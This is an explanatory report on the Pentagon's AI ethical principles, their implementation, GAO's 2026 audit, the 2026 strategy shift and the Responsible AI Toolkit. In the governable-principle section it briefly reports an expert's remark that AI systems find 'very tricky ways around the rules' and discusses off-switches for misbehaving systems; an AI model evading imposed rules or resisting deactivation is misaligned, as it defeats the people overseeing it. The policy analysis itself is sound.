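# The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

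## The 2019 recommendations and the five principles adopted in 2020

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a non-binding statement of how armed forces should develop and use AI. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Much of its wording comes from documents that the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; the administration has called it the Department of War since late 2025) wrote for its own use. The earliest is a set of five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory board proposed in October 2019 and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted, with changes, in February 2020.

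A protest at Google prompted the DoD to seek such principles. The company was working on Project Maven, a DoD programme that used AI to search surveillance footage for suspected militants, whom US forces might then attack. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. In their letter, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they objected to helping with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes". Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that DoD leaders knew they would depend on Silicon Valley for talent and feared more refusals, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis turned to the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), an independent committee that advises the department. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

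DoD had also committed itself, in its 2018 AI strategy, to writing ethical principles and advocating global guidelines for military AI. "Leading in military ethics and AI safety" was one of the strategy's five pillars. Congress had meanwhile charged the official coordinating DoD's AI work, the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), with developing ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations. JAIC led DoD's work on AI from 2018.

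The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, refers throughout to rivalry with China and Russia. China had publicly committed to leading the world in AI by 2030, and Russia was testing AI applications in live combat. The board concluded that DoD had to keep its technological advantage and should help shape international norms while few existed. The report's longer supporting document argues, partly on legal grounds, that the way DoD uses AI can generate norms for others, because customary international law grows out of what states do.

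### The board's study

DoD gave the board its task in July 2018, and the study took 15 months. The DIB held expert roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a federal government shutdown forced it to cancel the one at Harvard. The experts included Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist; a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In all, the board drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments.

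The board also tested the principles with people who would have to follow them. In a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise, participants applied them to policy scenarios and current intelligence about AI in warfare. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials questioned the draft, and the board used their comments to write recommendations that would not compromise "mission effectiveness". Officials from close partner nations joined about 25 DoD organisations in an informal working group that met monthly. Some foreign governments therefore saw the principles being developed years before the United States asked other states to endorse the Declaration.

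### What the five principles mean

The board based the *responsible* principle on the view that an AI system is a tool without legal or moral agency, so people have to answer for whatever it does. It described layers of responsibility, starting with the people who design, buy and test a system, followed by the commanders and operators who use it in fighting. After the fighting, the layers are military justice procedures and the liability of the United States as a state. A commander who orders operators to use an AI targeting aid can carry that responsibility only if she has adequate information about how the aid behaves, relevant training and a grasp of the situation. The principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomous weapons. The board kept the phrase for the reason US diplomats had given in 2016, that the right level varies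 with the weapon, its mission, the risk and how close civilians are.

*Equitable.* If promotion boards unfairly passed over some groups of officers, a model trained on those decisions to select officers for higher rank may do the same. The DIB avoided the usual word, "fairness", because DoD seeks an unfair advantage over adversaries to deter them. The DIB expected the principle to matter more outside combat than in it. It also considered some bias desirable, such as a targeting system's bias towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

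*Traceable.* The board had in mind documentation that lets someone reconstruct how people developed and used a system. Developers would record where the training data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they had foreseen. In the field, logs would show who used the system and for what purpose, so that DoD could notice when a unit was using a model for a task it wasn't designed for. This can be hard for a small drone at the front, since a light, low-power machine may lack the storage to keep a full record for review after the mission.

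Under the *reliable* principle, a system should have a defined domain of use, and DoD should test it within that domain for as long as it is in service. If engineers use fresh data to update a model already deployed in a theatre of war, they in effect create a new model, and errors in the data and the model can accumulate unless someone checks both again. The board called traditional testing methods insufficient for machine-learning systems that keep learning, and conceded that adequate testing of many interacting AI systems might be impossible.

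Under the *governable* principle, it should be possible to stop a system that leaves its domain or starts to misbehave. The board worried that opposing AI systems, for instance in cyber operations, could escalate a conflict too quickly for commanders to find a way out. It pointed to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices cross a threshold. Military versions could limit the force a system may use, separate AI cyber systems from one another, or require several layers of authorisation.

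This last principle took up most of the board's debate on 31 October 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'" before all members voted in favour. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, warned that AI systems had found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* reported that he wanted a switch that a human operator or an automatic mechanism could trigger. The draft had called only for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems. Some members thought this left too much to chance, Klare wrote, and the board amended it to require "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The board still did not require every system to have a complete off switch. DoD already owned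 weapons without AI that it could not recall after a certain point, and the board noted that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department".

### From recommendation to policy

Esper signed the principles in a memo that DoD released on 24 February 2020, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020). They were still partly meant to win back the technology companies, as AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, told reporters that the Maven dispute might have ended differently if DoD had had such principles three years earlier and had been open about its aims. Schmidt said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* that the decision showed "countries around the world" that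 the United States would lead democracies in adopting technology responsibly.

All five names survived from the board's version, but DoD rewrote the sentence under each of them.

| Principle | DIB, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | DoD personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
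| Equitable | DoD "should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias", in combat or non-combat systems, "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | DoD "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | DoD's AI engineering should be advanced enough that "technical experts" understand the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | DoD will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" have this understanding, with the same auditable records |
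| Reliable | Systems should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use"; DoD should test their "safety, security, and robustness" within it throughout their life | Capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses"; DoD will test their "safety, security, and effectiveness" within those uses throughout their life |
| Governable | Systems should do their intended job, "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption", and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Capabilities will do their intended job, "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and DoD will be able to "disengage or deactivate" those that show "unintended behavior" |

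DoD's announcement gave no reasons for the changes, so any interpretation of them has to rely on the two texts and the board's explanations.

The change from "should" to "will" strengthens all five principles, partly because an advisory board can only recommend, while a secretary of defence can commit the department. The third principle also changed in substance. The board had described the level of skill DoD's engineers should reach, whereas DoD made a commitment about the AI capabilities it develops and deploys. DoD also replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", a broader term, though DoD decides who counts as relevant. It can include the commander who orders a system's use and the lawyer who advises her, both of whom the board had said in its supporting document should understand the technology.

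Replacing "human beings" with "DoD personnel" mostly makes the first principle workable, because a department can train and discipline its own staff but cannot bind all of humanity. However, the new wording leaves out the private companies that build much of the technology, although the board had wanted vendors and contractors to think about responsibility from the outset.

"Minimize" is likewise a more practical word than "avoid". The board acknowledged in a footnote that every AI system carries some bias from the choice of data, measures and algorithms. But the 2019 text asked DoD to avoid only unintended bias that would harm people. DoD's version covers all unintended bias, but it only requires DoD to minimize that bias and no longer mentions harm to people, such as an officer whom a model passes over or a civilian whom it mistakes for a fighter. On balance, this is a weaker commitment.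 The loss of "combat or non-combat" matters less, because DoD stated separately that all five principles apply to both.

The most serious weakening is the removal of "outcomes" from the first principle. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), a commentary from a Washington think tank, had called that word the most important part of the principle. Without it, an official can accept responsibility for deploying a system properly but deny responsibility for what it then did. A plausible defence of the change is that commanders are judged under the law of war, DoD's name for international humanitarian law, by the information they had at the time, and DoD may not have wanted to make individuals answer for results that nobody could foresee. A narrower wording could have met that concern without dropping outcomes altogether.

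Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also somewhat weakened the testing requirement. A system can be effective, in that it achieves its purpose, without being robust enough to keep working when conditions change or an enemy feeds it deceptive inputs. For example, a classifier may identify vehicles well on a test range but fail in smoke or against a pattern painted to fool it. "Security" still covers some attacks, and a demanding tester could count such failures as ineffectiveness, but the adopted principle did not require DoD to test for robustness by name.

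For the fifth principle, DoD returned almost to the draft that the board had found too weak. The practical loss is smaller than that history suggests. The 2019 text called for "human or automated" shutdown, so a switch that only a human could throw would have satisfied it too. The 2020 text dropped the acknowledgement that some systems may act too fast for a human to stop them. Similarly, "unintended behavior" logically includes escalation, and "consequences" is broader than "harm or disruption". But this principle mattered to arms control specialists because of the risk of escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. The five principles adopted in February 2020 do not mention escalation, so an engineer reading them would not learn that it was a concern.

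### The other recommendations and the early objections

The board had added twelve recommendations for putting its principles into practice. Several concerned research, training and an annual conference. Later DoD documents took up four:

- formal adoption through official channels, which Esper's memo accomplished within four months;
- a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary of defence, to check that AI projects were consistent with the principles;
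- better methods for testing and evaluating AI, with new infrastructure where existing procedures fell short;
- a taxonomy of DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature technology could spread quickly in low-risk uses while riskier applications received more scrutiny.

Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* rightly counted the taxonomy among the board's "most consequential recommendations". The principles apply to both payroll tools and missiles, so a project team cannot judge how much testing or supervision is enough without a ranking of risks. DoD made the JAIC responsible for coordinating the work. The next general instruction was a memorandum on implementation, which the Department of Defense (2021) issued in May 2021.

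Critics objected first to the principles' vagueness. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had taken part in the board's consultations, called them "a bit of an ethics-washing project" in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, and said that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Shanahan replied that the principles were deliberately broad. As Input's *Pentagon has new suggestions, er, guidelines for ethical AI* paraphrased him, this kept the military from having to follow outdated rules in a fast-moving field. That is a fair reason to leave technical details out of a memo, but a weaker defence of "appropriate". The word will not become outdated, and it gives an investigator no way to show that a given level of judgment was too low. The board could have supplied some criteria, since the 2016 American statement it quoted lists the relevant factors,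 but it chose to call the existing phrase "a standard to continue using".

Some members of the public asked the board to support a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association urged it to require human control over all weapons and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators. The board did neither, insisting that AI and autonomy are different and leaving autonomous weapons to the existing directive. Its appendix on the law of war followed DoD's legal manual, which places legal duties on people, so the person using a weapon, rather than the weapon itself, must be able to judge whether an attack is lawful.

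The Defense Innovation Board also answered its critics more generally by saying that the principles rested on the Constitution, US statutes and the law of war, and covered only the new questions that AI raised. It wrote that they were meant "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". This answer is somewhat convincing for combat, because DoD already trains its forces in the law of war, investigates alleged violations and can punish them. It is much less convincing for the promotion model or the logistics tool, because DoD had no formal ethics framework outside combat, as the board admitted. The board expected the second principle to matter most there.

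Existing law also sets no penalty for breaking the principles themselves. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made this complaint in its headline. DoD named an office to coordinate the work, but its announcement set no consequence for projects that fell short, and the principles depended on whether the department's leaders took an interest in them. In January 2026, the department's leaders issued an AI strategy that does not mention the principles, Defense One (2026) reported.

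## The 2022 implementation plan and what was carried out

For 15 months after Esper adopted the principles, DoD had no department-wide plan for applying them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered one on 26 May 2021, in the memorandum that laid out the Department of Defense's approach to Responsible AI. She reaffirmed the five principles and added six "foundational tenets". The principles describe how AI systems, and the people who build and use them, should behave. The tenets describe the work DoD has to do as an organisation to make that likely:

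- *Governance*: oversight and accountability for DoD as a whole and within each component (DoD's word for its services, commands and agencies), with clear policies and incentives to adopt them.
- *Warfighter trust*: training for the people who use AI, and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- *Product and acquisition lifecycle*: tools, policies and guidance for managing the risks of an AI product throughout its development and purchase.
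- *Requirements validation*: Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements a system has to meet, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves for several services at once.
- *Ecosystem*: cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, partly to "advance global norms grounded in shared values".
- *Workforce*: recruiting, training and keeping staff who understand Responsible AI.

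The tenets do not match the principles one to one. For example, the reliable principle calls for testing, and the testing framework falls under the warfighter trust tenet. But reliability also depends on whether the requirements include a standard for it, because contractors build what the requirements specify. The ecosystem tenet made international norms part of DoD's programme 21 months before the United States launched the Declaration.

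Hicks put the JAIC in charge and created a Responsible AI Working Council to coordinate the work. Its members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and the offices responsible for law, budgets, weapons testing and privacy, among others. She gave the council 150 days, until late October 2021, to write a final plan. DoD published the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), in June 2022.

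By then DoD had replaced the office in charge of the principles. The JAIC had reported to the department's chief information officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In December 2021 Hicks, DoD's second-ranking leader, ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which would report directly to her. That arrangement lasted three years. Hicks later said that she wanted an "empowered" office.

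### From tenets to tasks

The Pathway divides the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns those efforts to named DoD offices. The efforts were meant to supply the tools, processes and resources for applying the ethical principles at every stage of a system's life, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DoD grouped the efforts by tenet, so tracing one back to an ethical principle takes some interpretation.

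The governance tenet supports the responsible principle by calling for oversight within each component. Under one line of effort, the components were to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, who would support the other tasks. CDAO officials told GAO that this was among the first lines of effort finished.

The reliable principle and the lifecycle tenet both cover a system's whole life. The tenet's main product was the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which project teams can use from planning onwards.

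Work on the traceable principle has gone more slowly. The principle requires "relevant personnel" to understand the AI they work with, which falls under the workforce tenet. Hicks's memorandum gave the Working Council until October 2021 to present a framework listing the skills DoD needed. Yet in a separate review, GAO had to recommend that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. Until DoD knows who its AI staff are, it cannot easily check what they understand. DoD partially agreed with the recommendation. In August 2024 it planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, and said it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further information.

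Under the Pathway, the CDAO writes guidance and policy, while the services and agencies carry it out and find the staff and resources themselves. This is sensible in that a service such as the Navy knows its own systems better than a central office does. But a service or agency short of money or expertise can neglect its tasks, and the CDAO's guidance had limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, noted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo rather than a "department instruction".

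DoD argued that this work would speed up adoption. As GAO summarises the Pathway, Responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes uncertainty and hesitation. An analyst who has seen no test results for a target-recognition tool may ignore it or recheck everything it flags, in which case DoD gains little by fielding it early. The argument gives commanders a self-interested reason to care about ethics. However, testing and training delay fielding, and their benefits come only afterwards. Leaders who measure how quickly a system is fielded will see the delay but not the benefit.

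### What the GAO review found

A Senate committee called for GAO's review in its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and GAO published the results on 14 October. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use case each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. DoD had counted 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that its ten cases could not support conclusions about the whole department.

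The answers, as NPR and EconoTimes reported them, were these:

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements for the system | Four had none aligned with the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
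| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

Components had made more progress on committees than on the systems themselves. As Czyz noted, some projects were at an early stage, so their teams might reasonably not yet know how they would monitor their products. The missing requirements are harder to excuse, because Hicks had made requirements a separate tenet four years earlier and writing a safeguard into a specification is cheaper than adding it to a finished system.

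Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports practical obstacles that respondents described. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. DoD can hardly satisfy the traceable principle for a model if the company that made it will not explain how it was built.

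The CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, EconoTimes reported. DoD had therefore completed 35, or about 55%, almost four years after it published the Pathway. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with a DoD management plan's targets of 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by September 2026. DoD was still just short of its 2024 target. The percentage is a crude measure, since appointing an official counts as much as building a testing framework. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO had tracked finished tasks without developing metrics for Responsible AI itself, although Hicks had asked for metrics in 2021.

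The plan left execution to the components, and the Working Council was supposed to connect them with the CDAO. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. EconoTimes reported that GAO attributed the gap to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI, and that the council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four components said they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny adds that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its Pathway tasks and that the Air Force struggled to learn from other components while building its own governance structure.

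The other problem was a staff shortage in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. In 2023 DoD authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

That reorganisation began in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said it signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters expected it to connect research more closely with deployment. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office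 could now move faster and concentrate on delivering AI. Both sides may be right, since an office can deliver more software while losing the standing to make others follow its guidance.

However, the reorganisation cannot explain everything GAO found. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the administration that had written the Pathway, and GAO finished its survey in mid-August 2025. Responsible AI was already getting too little attention before DoD's current leaders changed what the term meant.

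GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. DoD agreed with both new recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had not implemented either by 22 October. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would do so and got no answer.

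### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He directed DoD to become an "AI-first" fighting force and launched seven pace-setting projects, ranging from new ways of fighting with AI to a service that gives three million staff access to commercial models. The CDAO was to measure how quickly the projects deployed AI, but none of the metrics Hegseth ordered concerned safety. DoD would decide future funding mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected missions.

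Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in one paragraph, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred DoD from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models. DoD's acquisition chief had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

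Hegseth also used the memorandum to call for a "wartime approach to blockers". He wanted to eliminate blockers "to" data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list more likely treats testing and certification as obstacles themselves, since it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but it could mean removing whatever gets in the way of testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the same official who now oversees the CDAO, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The principles, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, and the memorandum does not exempt them.

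Hicks and Hegseth both wanted DoD to adopt AI quickly but disagreed about what was slowing it down. Hicks blamed users' distrust, which she thought testing and training could cure, while Hegseth blamed procedure. In a January speech that NPR quoted, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable". GAO's findings give him some support, since DoD took more than a year to write the Pathway and then left nearly half of it undone. But they do not show that Responsible AI delayed any system, and with only three people in its central office, it seems unlikely to have delayed many.

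### What the strategy does to the five principles

Hegseth did not rescind the principles, so formally they still apply. His directives affect some of them far more than others.

The reliable principle is the most at risk. Besides treating testing as a possible obstacle, Hegseth wanted DoD to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The DIB had warned in 2019 that an updated model is in effect a new one, which engineers have to check again. They would have to recheck each release within that time or rely on the vendor's tests. As a substitute, Hegseth proposed constant experimentation in the field, with feedback from operators within days. That should work for faults that users notice, such as a bad summary of a report, but it is a poor way to find rare failures or ones that an enemy waits until a battle to trigger.

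The strategy changes what counts as bias under the equitable principle. DoD promised in 2020 to minimise unintended bias of every kind, while Hegseth was concerned with political slant in a model's answers. The two concerns overlap, and a good objectivity benchmark could address both. But the officer-promotion model that worried the DIB might show no political slant and still pass over qualified people. Since the memorandum doesn't define "tuning", a developer who corrected that model might be accused of tuning it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that DoD's contracting office issued further guidance to its buyers on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in October 2026.

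The core of the responsible principle still applies. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law of war in place and, if anything, puts more of the responsibility on DoD personnel, because the vendor no longer has a say in what they do with a model. But DoD loses a check from outside the chain of command. The duty to exercise "care" is also in some tension with Hegseth's instruction to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

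Hegseth gave no order about shutting down systems that misbehave, which the governable principle covers. He did write that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant the word in this sense, he was accepting more of the unintended behaviour that the principle is meant to contain, which makes the ability to switch a system off more important. The Barrier Removal Board could still waive a requirement for an off switch if that requirement was based only on policy.

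The memorandum weakens the traceable principle less than the others and may even strengthen it a little, because it requires components to keep catalogues of their data and buy modular systems with documented interfaces. Engineers can use these records to learn what data DoD holds and how the parts of a system connect, but not how a company trained the model inside, which was the Air Force's complaint. Users also have less time to learn a model's weaknesses if DoD replaces it every few months.

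It is still unclear how much of the older guidance will survive. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the strategy but set no deadline. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way DoD implements its ethical principles. CDAO officials told GAO that their Policy Branch planned to write new AI policies or adjust existing ones, so the revision was apparently unfinished. President Trump has since had the CDAO rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that experts were urging DoD to tell the public more about the office, as the CDAO used to.

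### The dispute with Anthropic

DoD had tried to win technology companies back after the Maven dispute, but it took a harder line with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and restricts how customers may use it. DoD labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded Claude from its supply chain. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of DoD's position, which is that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two of the three judges found ample support for DoD's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

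Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that DoD skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

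DoD has a fair point that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation halfway through, but it could meet that concern by buying from someone else. Anthropic objects to a label whose effects go beyond a lost contract. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

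## The Responsible AI Toolkit

The CDAO developed the Responsible AI Toolkit (the Toolkit) to help project teams work out how to test a system and what to demand from the company that makes it, which the five principles do not cover. It contains a long questionnaire called the SHIELD assessment, a guide to scoring risks, worksheets and a catalogue of software tools. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes the Toolkit as the "cornerstone" of the Pathway.

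MeriTalk reported that the CDAO first issued the Toolkit in September 2023, for DoD employees only. The announcement of the public, interactive version, the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), is dated 14 November. Both versions came after the Declaration's launch, so the Toolkit cannot be a source of the original text. The September document came before the revised text, but the 2020 principles, on which both are based, more simply explain any resemblance.

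One of the Toolkit's two main models came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that buys commercial technology and is separate from the Defense Innovation Board. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the unit began work in March 2020, a month after Esper adopted the principles. It tested ways of applying them in several of its own AI prototype projects and published guidelines in November 2021. The guidelines cover planning, development and deployment, and include worksheets for teams to fill in. The CDAO kept the method of asking questions at each phase and extended it to seven stages.

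The other model was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in early 2023. The CDAO's risk guide adopts the framework's seven qualities of a trustworthy system, including some that DoD's principles do not name, such as privacy and explainability. The Toolkit also repeats, almost word for word, NIST's call for policies on "mapping, measuring, and managing" risk.

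### The SHIELD assessment

SHIELD stands for six activities. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* spreads the work over seven stages, from Intake to Use, which match the activities roughly:

- *Set Foundations* (Intake). The team looks for lessons from earlier projects, identifies the relevant laws and the people the system will affect, defines the use case and decides whether to go on.
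- *Hone Operationalizations* (Ideation and Assessment). The team turns the military need into technical specifications and lists what could go wrong. It writes each risk as a Statement of Concern, a note of a sentence or two with an estimated likelihood and impact. It then chooses a way to measure each concern, looks for gaps in the training data and asks whether the task needs AI at all.
- *Improve & Innovate* (Development/Acquisition). The team builds or buys the system and puts safeguards in place. In the CDAO's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, the questions include whether the contract gives DoD access to audit the model and whether both sides have budgeted for monitoring, retraining and user training.
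- *Evaluate Status* (testing, then Integration & Deployment). The team tests the system for "robustness and resilience", tries it on the hardware that units will use, and checks that its training for users worked.
- *Log for Traceability* (Integration & Deployment). The team brings its records up to date and sets up incident reporting. The CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* also has it consider protection for whistleblowers and a way for people whom the system harms to seek redress.
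- *Detect via Continuous Monitoring* (Use). The team watches for declining performance, retrains the model, plans for its retirement and records what it learned.

Some of these questions go further than the principles. DoD had removed the word "robustness" from the reliable principle, and the CDAO brought it back as a heading for tests. The responsible principle covers only DoD personnel, but the CDAO asks teams to agree with suppliers in advance on who will be accountable if a purchased system goes wrong.

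Each item in the questionnaire comes with a chart of who does what. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a presentation by the CDAO's acting chief of Responsible AI and a naval intelligence officer, defines the roles. The "responsible" person does the task and the "accountable" person gives final approval. Others support the work, give advice or receive updates. For example, a data scientist might measure error rates while the programme manager approves the result. This improves on a principle that makes "DoD personnel" responsible in general, but the CDAO also expects the Toolkit to be used by teams of one, where the same person does the work and approves it.

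When a team finds a risk, it can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The team then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after this response. Some questions are labeled "GATE", and the CDAO advises teams not to enter the next stage until they have dealt with them. *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the US Department of Defense's introductory guide to the Toolkit, leaves it to projects to define what passing a gate means. Because teams assess themselves, they can also move to the next stage with GATE questions unresolved unless another review stops them.

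### The risk guide and the tools

The CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* turns Statements of Concern into numerical risk scores. Assessors sort the risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. They rate the probability of each risk as very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (above 80%). They rate its consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, terms they must first define themselves. A table then combines the two ratings into a score. For example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, and safeguards that make it very unlikely reduce the score to 4.

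The team adds up the residual scores under each factor. If one AI system depends on another, the team also adds part of the other system's risk. In the CDAO's example, the first system has a social score of 7 and a 30% influence on the second, so the second system's social score rises by 2.1.

Decision makers set the acceptable limits. The CDAO gives the example of requiring every risk to score below 6 and every factor below 30, with no risk of harm to people or the environment. A project that exceeds its limits should go to a higher authority before anyone fields it. But the CDAO says it did not intend the guide's questions as "go/no-go criteria".

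The catalogue lists about 70 tools for tasks such as finding bias in data or estimating how certain a model is. Most are free, open-source programs from outside DoD. The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* calls the tools illustrations and disclaims any endorsement, so a team still has to get each one through DoD's normal software approval. The CDAO planned to replace many of them with tools of its own.

### An invented example

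In this invented example, an Army team wants to buy a model that finds vehicles in drone imagery and labels them military or civilian. Analysts will check the vehicles labeled military and pass some to officers who plan strikes. Before testing, the team decides that the model may miss at most 10% of military vehicles and mislabel at most 5% of civilian ones as military. The team then tests it on 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles in each of four settings.

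| Setting | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged as military |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, summer | 4% | 2% |
| Farmland, summer | 7% | 3% |
| Farmland, snow | 20% | 6% |
| Town, summer | 9% | 13% |
| Average | 10% | 6% |

*Reliable.* The average is close to a pass, but the CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* has the team ask whether its data is "representative of the use case/deployment context". The vendor trained the model mostly on summer images, and it does badly in snow. The team approves the tool for desert and summer farmland, and bars it from snow and towns until the vendor retrains it.

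*Equitable.* The CDAO asks how errors affect different sub-populations, so the team splits the town results by type of vehicle. Pickup trucks make up 30% of the town's civilian vehicles. The tool mislabels 34% of these pickups as military, compared with 4% of other civilian vehicles, because most pickups in the training images belonged to armed groups. The people at risk are therefore mainly those who drive pickups for a living. The team orders more images of civilian pickups and a new test, because barring the tool from towns would not fix the same fault on farmland.

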